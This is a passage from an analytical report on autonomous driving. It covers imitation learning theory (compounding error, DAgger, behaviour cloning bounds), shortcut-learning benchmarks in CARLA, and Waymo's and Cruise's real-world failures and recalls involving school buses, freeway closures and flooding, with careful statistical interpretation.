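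Two other approaches try to change the habits themselves. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains a model further on situations that arose while it was driving, shortly before an expert took over. On the changed routes, this raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points over SimLingo. The model also slowed and stopped for fully blocked roads, a scenario absent from its training. *RoG-DAgger* hypothesises that the model had learned a general response to an obstructed path by practising how to avoid its own mistakes.

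The second approach leaves the driving model unchanged and adds separate software around it. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine existing models with programmed skills, one of which calculates a path around an obstruction from its measured size and the free space beside it. The calculation does not depend on whether the obstruction is a cone or a hay bale. They developed the skills on other CARLA routes and tested them on Fail2Drive without further changes. SimLingo's success rate across standard and changed routes combined rose from 67 to 80 per cent, and the rate for another model, AutoMoT, rose from 64 to 82 per cent.

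Huang and colleagues then used AI coding agents to revise the skills, drawing on records from Fail2Drive runs. With the revised system, BridgeDrive solved 96.5 per cent of all routes. This shows that the failures can be fixed once engineers know about them, but the earlier figures are the better guide to performance in unfamiliar situations because the revised system was developed using the benchmark.

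### From the simulator to commercial cars

These percentages cannot be applied to robotaxis. CARLA has a small stock of objects and scenarios, and many of the models learned from a program that steers around every obstacle in much the same way. Real roadworks vary widely, and human drivers steer around them in different ways. Commercial datasets are also far larger and more varied, which should prevent models from relying on a shortcut as crude as a fixed arrangement of cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their results transfer directly to the real world.

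The same mechanism can operate outside the simulator, because it requires only that a cue and a cause occur together in nearly all the data. On real roads, for example, road workers almost always wear orange vests, and vehicles almost always point in the direction they travel. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit a badly towed pickup truck that was not pointing in the direction it was moving. Waymo did not publish enough about its software for outsiders to tell whether it had learned a shortcut. In a loosely similar case in Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the usual orientation for cars parked at odd angles.

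Commercial cars also contain more than a learned policy. A separate checking layer like Waymo's could reject a path through any solid object, though how much it helps depends on what it checks and on the sensor processing it relies on. A collision check would probably catch a plan to drive through a brick wall. It would help less when a car misreads a worker's stop sign, because the road ahead may be physically clear.

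The paired design applies to other driving systems more readily than the numbers do. A company can take a situation its policy handles well, change one feature in its own simulator and see whether the car responds to the cause or to something that usually appears with it. It could test a repair the same way before release, which might have revealed problems with some of the fixes for school buses and closed freeway lanes that later failed. The test covers only the features that someone thinks to change, and an engineer who has never seen a construction site without cones may not think of removing them.

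## How errors grow once the policy steers the car

On the road, a policy's mistakes change the car's position and therefore the next camera image, whereas in an open-loop test they have no effect on the next image.

### From a small drift to an unfamiliar view

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and the policy lets it point 1 degree too far left. An error that small barely affects a score averaged over many frames. But the car drifts left at 35 centimetres per second, and after two seconds it is 70 centimetres from where it should be.

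Good drivers seldom drift this far to the left, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. Many of the recorded cars in this position were probably changing lanes. A policy that has learned to associate the position with a lane change may steer further left, into a position even rarer in the recordings. Researchers call this process compounding error. Careful expert driving makes it worse in one respect, because experts who make fewer mistakes also record fewer recoveries.

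*RoG-DAgger*, the August 2026 study that retrained the driving model SimLingo on its own mistakes, compared the model's training data with its test drives in the CARLA simulator. The researchers measured time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would collide if they kept their current speed and direction. Very short times were common when SimLingo drove but scarce in its training data. Of 68 failed drives they analysed, 53 involved a collision. The researchers think accumulated small errors are the likely cause, but the comparison shows only that the car reached situations that were rare in its training data, which a single large error could also have caused.

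### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a drive of $T$ steps. Then, for a policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$,

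$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the extra cost can be as high as 10. At Urmson's estimate of ten decisions a second, 100 steps take ten seconds, and a cost of 10 equals one second of entirely wrong driving. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

The square appears because a longer drive has more opportunities for a mistake, about $T\varepsilon$ of them on average, and more steps for each mistake to spoil, up to $T$. The worst case is when all the errors come at the start. Suppose the policy is wrong 10 per cent of the time at the first step and never at the other 99, which still averages 0.001 per step. If the car cannot recover from that mistake, one drive in ten loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the first mistake tends to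 come later and spoil less of the drive, so the expected loss is about 4.9 steps.

Both calculations assume that the car never gets back to normal driving. If it recovers after five steps, the extra cost is only about $5T\varepsilon$, or 0.5, and grows in proportion to the length of the drive. The bound is therefore a worst case that a particular car may not reach. It is also uninformative beyond 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, because $T^2\varepsilon$ is then larger than $T$, the maximum possible cost of a drive.

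### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on what an expert would do in the situations that its own driving produces. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which does this in rounds. The first policy imitates recorded expert driving. That policy then drives, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The engineers add these labelled situations to the existing data, train a new policy on all of it, and let that policy drive in the next round. After the last round, they keep whichever policy does best in validation. The expert may share the controls in early rounds so that the policy spends less time in situations that a better one would never reach.

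For a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When $u$ is 1, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. For DAgger, $\varepsilon$ is measured on a harder set of situations, including some in which the car is already off course, so a real policy may have a higher error rate there than on the expert's own drives. Also, $u$ is small only if the expert can undo the mistake. A drift within the lane is easy to correct, but if the car is about to hit a truck and can no longer stop, even a perfect driver may be unable to avoid the crash. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

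Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. It is harder to use on public roads because it requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes in traffic. The expert also has to judge the right steering for a car they aren't controlling. Driving researchers therefore mostly use simulators, which limits the method to situations the simulator can produce. DAgger gives a policy practice in recovering from its own drift, but not in responding to a fallen motorcyclist unless someone has added one to the simulation.

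### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of recorded drives a learner needs depends on how training measures error. For years, the $T^2$ bound was a standard argument that imitation from recordings alone is inherently unreliable over long tasks, but their result shows that this conclusion was too broad.

Under the logarithmic loss, the policy gives a probability to every possible action, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action. The penalties over a drive add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. Training on this total limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the drive. A departure adds at most $T$ to the cost of the drive, even if the car never recovers, so the expected extra cost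 is at most $T$ times that chance.

Let $n$ be the number of recorded drives and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies from which training selects one. Leaving out constants, the older analysis and the new one give

$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If $\log|\Pi|/n$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 100, these come to 10 and 0.1 again, but this time the policy reaches the lower figure without driving during training. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A longer drive gives the policy more chances to go wrong, but it also contains more information about the expert, and training with the logarithmic loss uses that information.

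The result requires a deterministic expert, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same situation. One of the candidate policies must also match the expert, although Foster and colleagues extend their main results to cases without an exact match. Finally, the policy must use the same weights at every step, because quadratic growth returns if each step has separate weights. If the expert's actions vary in the same situation, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition similar to a small $u$ can prevent it.

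A driving network uses the same weights at every step, but the other conditions fit driving poorly. Drivers differ in whether they pass a fallen box on the left or the right. A driver may also slow down for a siren, and a policy that receives only camera images could not match that driver because it receives no sound. Many driving policies are trained on distance from the recorded path instead of the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues point out that squared and absolute errors have the same weakness as counting mistakes.

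Foster and colleagues' experiments support their theory in simpler settings. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, policies trained with the logarithmic loss imitated experts that were themselves programs trained by reinforcement learning. Relative to the total reward available, the policies fell no further behind the experts when the task was longer. Foster and colleagues accept that plain imitation probably is unstable in some real applications and that interactive training helps, but they say current theory is too coarse to explain why. The Nvidia driving policies that stopped improving in closed-loop tests as their training data grew are a reason to keep taking compounding error seriously.

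### Taking over before the crash

*RoG-DAgger* applies the idea selectively, recording the moments around an expert takeover instead of labelling every situation the policy reaches. The researchers, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, let SimLingo drive CARLA's training routes in two runs.

In one run, the expert program takes over after an infraction such as a collision or a red-light violation. The researchers keep the two seconds before the takeover, labelled with what the expert would have done, and two seconds of the expert's recovery. In the other run, the expert takes over earlier, when a short forward simulation predicts a collision that braking alone would not prevent. The researchers try to time this takeover close to what they call the "point of no return", the last moment at which some plan still avoids the crash. From this run they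 keep only the two seconds after the takeover. In both runs, the expert also gets the car moving again if it has been stuck for a long time.

PDM-Lite, the hand-written program usually used as the expert for this job, often failed to produce safe plans for the model to learn from. When the researchers simulated its plans for 9,565 moments shortly before a takeover, about 30 per cent still led to a predicted collision. PDM-Lite mostly reacts to moving traffic by braking along a fixed route, and by then braking was often too late. The researchers' modified version can also shift its path sideways, in steps of 20 centimetres up to 3 metres, and inside a junction it can keep moving at a quarter or half of its current speed. It plans only around road users within the camera's field of view, so that the model doesn't learn to react to things it cannot see.

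The researchers collected about 51,000 samples in this way and trained SimLingo further on a mixture of three parts new data to one part original data. The original data was there to stop the model from forgetting its earlier training. The results, as percentages of routes solved or as driving scores out of 100, were:

| Test | SimLingo | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, routes solved | 67.3% | 73.5% |
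| Longest6 v2, driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive standard routes, solved | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive changed routes, solved | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The doubled score on Longest6 v2 fits the theory best, because its routes are about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's, so an early mistake has more time to matter. On Fail2Drive, which pairs familiar routes with altered versions of them, retraining hardly changed the result on familiar routes but reduced the relative loss on altered ones from 30.6 to 17.5 per cent.

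The baselines in the table are SimLingo's published scores, but the researchers started from a version with a newer vision-language network. That version solved 66.4 per cent of Bench2Drive's routes, so the gain on that benchmark was slightly larger than the table shows. The researchers give no separate Fail2Drive score for that version, so some of the improvement on changed routes could come from the new network.

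A conventional DAgger setup with PDM-Lite as the expert solved only 66.7 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes, barely better than the starting model, even though PDM-Lite solves 92 per cent when it controls the car itself, against 82 per cent for the modified expert. The setups also differed in when the expert took over, so the choice of expert may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect this result from the condition on $u$, because a model learns little from an expert that cannot avoid the coming crash.

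The model still failed in some situations after retraining. In Fail2Drive's "Construction Permutations" scenario, which alters the objects that mark a construction site, it solved all the standard routes but only 40 per cent of the changed ones. It solved 20 per cent of the routes with a wall across the road. In the category where the car should ignore an unfamiliar but harmless change, its combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7. The researchers suspect that the model drives too cautiously near irregular construction sites, which can make the car run out of time. Their method also needs a simulator in which the model can crash, and its short forward simulations assume that other road users will not react to the car.

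### Rare sequences of common events

A car can also end up in an unfamiliar situation without having drifted into it through its own mistakes. Several ordinary events may happen in an unusual order, and the right action may then depend on something that is no longer visible. The probability of such a chain is a product. For events $A$, $B$ and $C$ in that order,

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B).$$

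Each factor can be fairly large while the product is tiny. Recordings may therefore include every event many times and still lack the sequence.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then began pulling over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

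The law firm Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report on its investigation for Cruise included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. A camera still had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision.

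Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. Here it made the situation much worse, because a person had been in front of the car a moment earlier. The software misjudged what kind of collision had occurred, and the car then pulled over, so in a broad sense one error grew into another. But Exponent's explanation gives no grounds for blaming imitation learning, since a programmed rule could have produced the decision to pull over just as well as a learned policy.

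### An officer out of view

A less serious crash, on 8 May 2026, also depended on something the car could no longer see. Waymo described it in NHTSA recall 26E087, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one signalled the Waymo car to stop. It stopped, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

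A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event, although the published version omits the day. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and entered the junction while an officer was directing another car through it. It slowed to yield, but the two cars collided. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed. The report does not mention a blocked view of the officer. If it is the same crash, that detail became public only with the recall, six months later.

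Each event was ordinary on its own. Police direct traffic at roadworks and broken traffic lights, and large vehicles block the view at junctions every day. But a clear junction with no officer in sight can look the same whether or not an officer has just told the car to wait. A system that uses only current sensor data cannot tell the two cases apart. The car has to store the instruction and follow it until somebody cancels it.

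AutoSpies is guessing about the software when it comments that the car "apparently forgot" the officer's order. All that is known about the cause is that the car lost sight of the officer and then moved off. The software may have dropped the instruction, or it may have kept it and wrongly treated the clear junction as permission to go. The account does not establish whether learned or hand-written code made that decision. The incident is not a clear case of compounding error in Ross and Bagnell's sense, since the car's first action, stopping, was correct.

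The hand-signal recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as does a separate recall over closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo began sending out updated software for the hand-signal problem in mid-September. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and filed the recall on 19 November.

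A company could collect many examples of traffic officers and still miss this failure. To use invented numbers, suppose officers are directing traffic at one junction in 10,000, and something blocks the car's view of the officer at one in 20 of those. Suppose the junction looks clear during one in ten of these blockages, and in one in ten of those cases another vehicle is about to cross. A million recorded junctions would then include about 100 with officers, which may look like reasonable coverage, but only about five with a blocked view. The chance that even one of them showed the whole sequence would be about 5 per cent.

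With the same numbers, the complete sequence occurs at one junction in 20 million. A car that moves off whenever it loses sight of the officer and the way looks clear would do so at one junction in two million, and nine times out of ten it would hit nothing. Engineers could find the problem from these harmless cases before a crash, but only if they search the logs for cars that moved before the officer let them go.

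## Repaired failures that came back: school buses and closed freeway lanes

Once engineers know about a failure, they can send new software to every car in a fleet within weeks. The update may correct the behaviour in some scenes but not in others that a person would consider the same situation. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company installed software meant to prevent this.

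### The bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out, and a second arm extended at the front to keep children from crossing too close to it. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along its left side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October with the document *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

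Austin's school district had video of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses before it knew about the problem. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch illegal passing, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, but the news from Atlanta prompted the district's police to review the footage. The violations began in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools counted six cases between May and 11 November. Just as many cases could have gone uncounted in a city whose buses have no cameras.

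Waymo gave its explanation in December, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. According to Waymo, the feature itself had not changed and had never caused this behaviour before the release.

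Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and the fleet received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November, and of no collisions.

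The 10 December recall of 3,067 vehicles brought no new software. It registered the November update as the official remedy. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs, but they were the same repair.

### Violations after the update

On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that they had recorded 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November that updates were in place, according to the letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one of the five, the car drove off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so a violation on 1 December is stronger evidence than these five that the repair failed. In that case, a Waymo car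 passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights on for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email of 24 November from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall but kept its cars on the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

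In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours, saying it wanted to collect data on light patterns and conditions. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had recorded 24.

That is five more than on 20 November. The district had roughly five weeks of school in between, not counting the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the expected number for that period is 7 or 8, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. The Austin count is therefore consistent with either a modest improvement or none.

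### A car that stopped and asked

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up students on an undivided street with two through lanes in each direction. Its lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

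Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026) overstates the finding in its title, since the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but the software had also failed to determine, in good light and at a standstill, whether a bus with two stop arms out was loading children, and Waymo had built the system so that one wrong answer could undo a correct stop. Retraining the driving policy on more school buses might have removed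 the need to ask the agent, but it would not have corrected the agent's answer.

The number of other violations that began this way is unknown. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) when each car had requested help and what criteria had to be met before a remote agent could let it pass a stopped bus.

### Most incidents came after the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. NHTSA opened this one because "a majority of incidents" came after Waymo finished the update, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also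 notes that a query is not a finding.

A majority sounds damning, but the fleet drove far more after the update than before it. From mid-September 2025, when the faulty release was in wide use, to 17 November is nine weeks, or about 18 million miles at two million a week. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so it drove something like 135 million miles between the update and that June. Suppose the update had cut the rate of violations per mile by 80 per cent. If the old rate was $r$ per million miles, the count would be

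$$18r\ \text{before}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 135\times 0.2\,r=27r\ \text{after},$$

and most incidents would still have come after the remedy. The break-even point is a cut of about 87 per cent. Starting the first period in May, when the Atlanta cases began, lowers it to somewhere above 60 per cent. People also started looking for violations only after September 2025, so the earlier count is probably too low.

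NHTSA's finding that most of the failures happened after the repair shows that the repair was incomplete, because a complete one would have prevented them. The repair may still have helped.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A citation needs a camera or a police officer, so violations could have occurred without one. Schools were closed for much of the summer, but April, May and the autumn term up to early November still make about 20 weeks of school. At half a violation a week in Austin alone, a third of the earlier rate, the expected number would be ten, and the chance of none would be $e^{-10}$, or less than 1 in 20,000. If the district kept checking its videos and Waymo kept driving there at school times, the cars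 did get better, mostly because of something Waymo changed after the November 2025 update.

### Human drivers and the same buses

Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of the illegal school bus passes in Austin. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed the cameras.

Koopman objects that there are far more human drivers than robotaxis. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to 12 per hundred cars, while he estimates around one per hundred for residents. But each robotaxi also drives more. According to NHTSA's figures for October 2025, about 2,000 robotaxis drove two million miles a week. That is 1,000 miles each, roughly four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would shrink the gap from twelvefold to threefold. The gap would widen again if the residents' 7,000 offences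 were counted over a full year, because Waymo's 24 occurred in about five months.

He also quotes the district's police, who found that about 98 per cent of people who received a citation did not receive a second one that term, and takes this as a sign that people learn from a ticket. But the figure could be that high even if nobody learned anything. If one driver in a hundred commits a recorded violation in a term purely by chance, more than 99 per cent of those with one violation will have no second. The fall in the yearly total after the cameras arrived is better evidence.

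The fairest comparison would be violations per stopped bus. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do so better than people, Education Week (2026) reported. With one or two recorded violations a week in autumn 2025, that suggests a failure in perhaps one encounter in a few thousand, or more often if many violations went unrecorded. So the cars usually did stop. The defect was systematic in that every car had it, but it caused violations only in particular arrangements of bus, road and traffic.

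### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Around that time, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta school bus an "edge case" and said that freeways have different ones. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* also quotes a Waymo engineering director who said that construction and police activity can differ there, and both caused problems within a year.

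The first recall concerned construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into scheduled roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars get information about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into the roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips.

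One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS San Francisco that during a ride in May he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The 13 incidents fell on only three dates. As with the badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, one unusual scene can cause the same failure in every car that encounters it, so there may have been no more than three or four independent failures. The incidents also differed, with cars missing a sign on a ramp in Phoenix and driving through a line of cones in the Bay Area. Waymo attributed them to failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

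Waymo's amended filing of 2 July describes a software remedy that recognizes construction zones better, gives a higher priority to avoiding them, and slows the car whenever it detects that the car may be inside one. Waymo also made operational changes, including more ways for remote staff to help a car that had driven into a construction zone. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

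### The freeway ban

Eleven more incidents with closed freeway lanes occurred between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Three happened days after Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

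California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into areas where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department complained the November incidents came after both an earlier restriction and the corrective actions Waymo took after May. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its fix works. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

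On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall for the closed lanes covering 4,488 vehicles, but it did not yet have a final remedy. Waymo said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times. That is reassuring about how the cars behave once they are in a closed lane, but it is weaker evidence that road workers are safe. By the rule of three, a couple of dozen incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as roughly one in eight incursions.

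More driving may account for some of the later incidents. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June software reduced the failure rate.

### Keeping the car away from the problem

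In another recall that spring, Waymo's interim remedy restricted where its cars could drive instead of changing the driving software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. From the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while it worked on a final remedy.

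In the sum $F=\sum_i p_i f_i$, such a restriction lowers $p_i$, the share of driving in the dangerous class, whereas a software correction lowers $f_i$, the failure rate within it. A restriction works at once and needs no training examples, but it depends on the company knowing where the danger will be. According to CBS News, Waymo had to pause its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Those may not have been the fast roads that the recall was about. Freeway closures are also hard to avoid this way, because although some are on a published schedule, a crew can close a lane at short notice.

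School buses are the easiest of these hazards to avoid because they run on a timetable. Koopman argued that Waymo should have treated stopped buses as outside its operational design domain until it had a working repair, and pointed out that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon business by keeping its cars off the road at school times, but there seems to be no technical obstacle to doing so.

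### Why the repairs did not hold

The simplest explanation for why the school bus violations continued after the repair is that there were several faults and Waymo repaired only one. Its account covers cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on. But Koopman watched the videos and found many in which the car did not visibly slow down, and Hafezizadeh said the same about some of the cars in Austin. Atlanta's cases also began in May, before the August release that Waymo blames. Waymo's own report describes an increase in such events, which implies that some had happened before.

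Alternatively, the retraining data may have included too few kinds of encounters with school buses. The cars in Atlanta and Austin approached buses from a side street and from the opposite lanes of a wide road, with other traffic passing or waiting. A four-hour session with two cars and seven buses in a parking lot can supply many light patterns, but hardly any of those arrangements. When Zheng and colleagues more than doubled the examples of one rare kind of merge, the error on it fell by about 17 per cent, a useful improvement that still left most of the error. Waymo has not published what data it trained on or how much of the correction involved training, so this explanation remains a guess.

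Both recalls also describe a conflict between two aims. A car should wait for school buses but not block them, and it should stay out of closed lanes but avoid hazards in its own. Each aim is common in the data by itself, but scenes where they conflict are much rarer. Engineers who adjust the balance for the scenes they know about may find that it is wrong for the next one, or that cars now hesitate where they used to drive well.

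Koopman speculates that a move toward end-to-end learning lies behind the school-bus failures. He had predicted that this approach would do better in ordinary traffic but be hard to control when engineers tried to fix edge cases. The evidence for his explanation is thin. He thought the problem had appeared suddenly, which the cases from May contradict, and Waymo's description of a new prediction method disrupting an older feature sounds more like a familiar problem with systems made of separate parts. His related point is much stronger: miles driven on earlier software are weak evidence about a behaviour that a new release can change. The same would be true of an underspecified learned policy, since two versions with equal average scores can fail in different rare situations.

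The data that could separate these explanations exist. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which software it was running at each incident, what had caused each incident, and what Waymo had changed in the system since March 2020. The failure rate per encounter for each software release would separate the effect of the repair from the effect of fleet growth, and the causes would show whether the old fault remained or a different one had replaced it. School buses are common enough to measure this rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a repaired car fails at most once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, which a fleet that meets thousands of stopped school buses a week can collect within a few months. Freeway closures are rarer and their layouts change from night to night, so Waymo would need much longer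 to collect the same evidence on the road.

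## What an average safety record shows and what it hides

During the months when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, they also crashed far less often than human drivers. Both can be true because the usual safety record counts only crashes, and Waymo knew of no collisions from those passes. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about the average mile in the five areas the figure covers (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), but much weaker evidence about any particular kind of situation, road or person.

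### Building the human benchmark

Waymo publishes the differences and the percentages, and the totals follow from them. A difference of 55 serious crashes and a reduction of 94.8 per cent mean that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3. The same calculation gives:

| Crash outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
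| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The human column starts from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. People don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo divides the police count of injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting in the serious injury or airbag counts.

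Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for location. Robotaxis go where the customers are, often in dense districts with many crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

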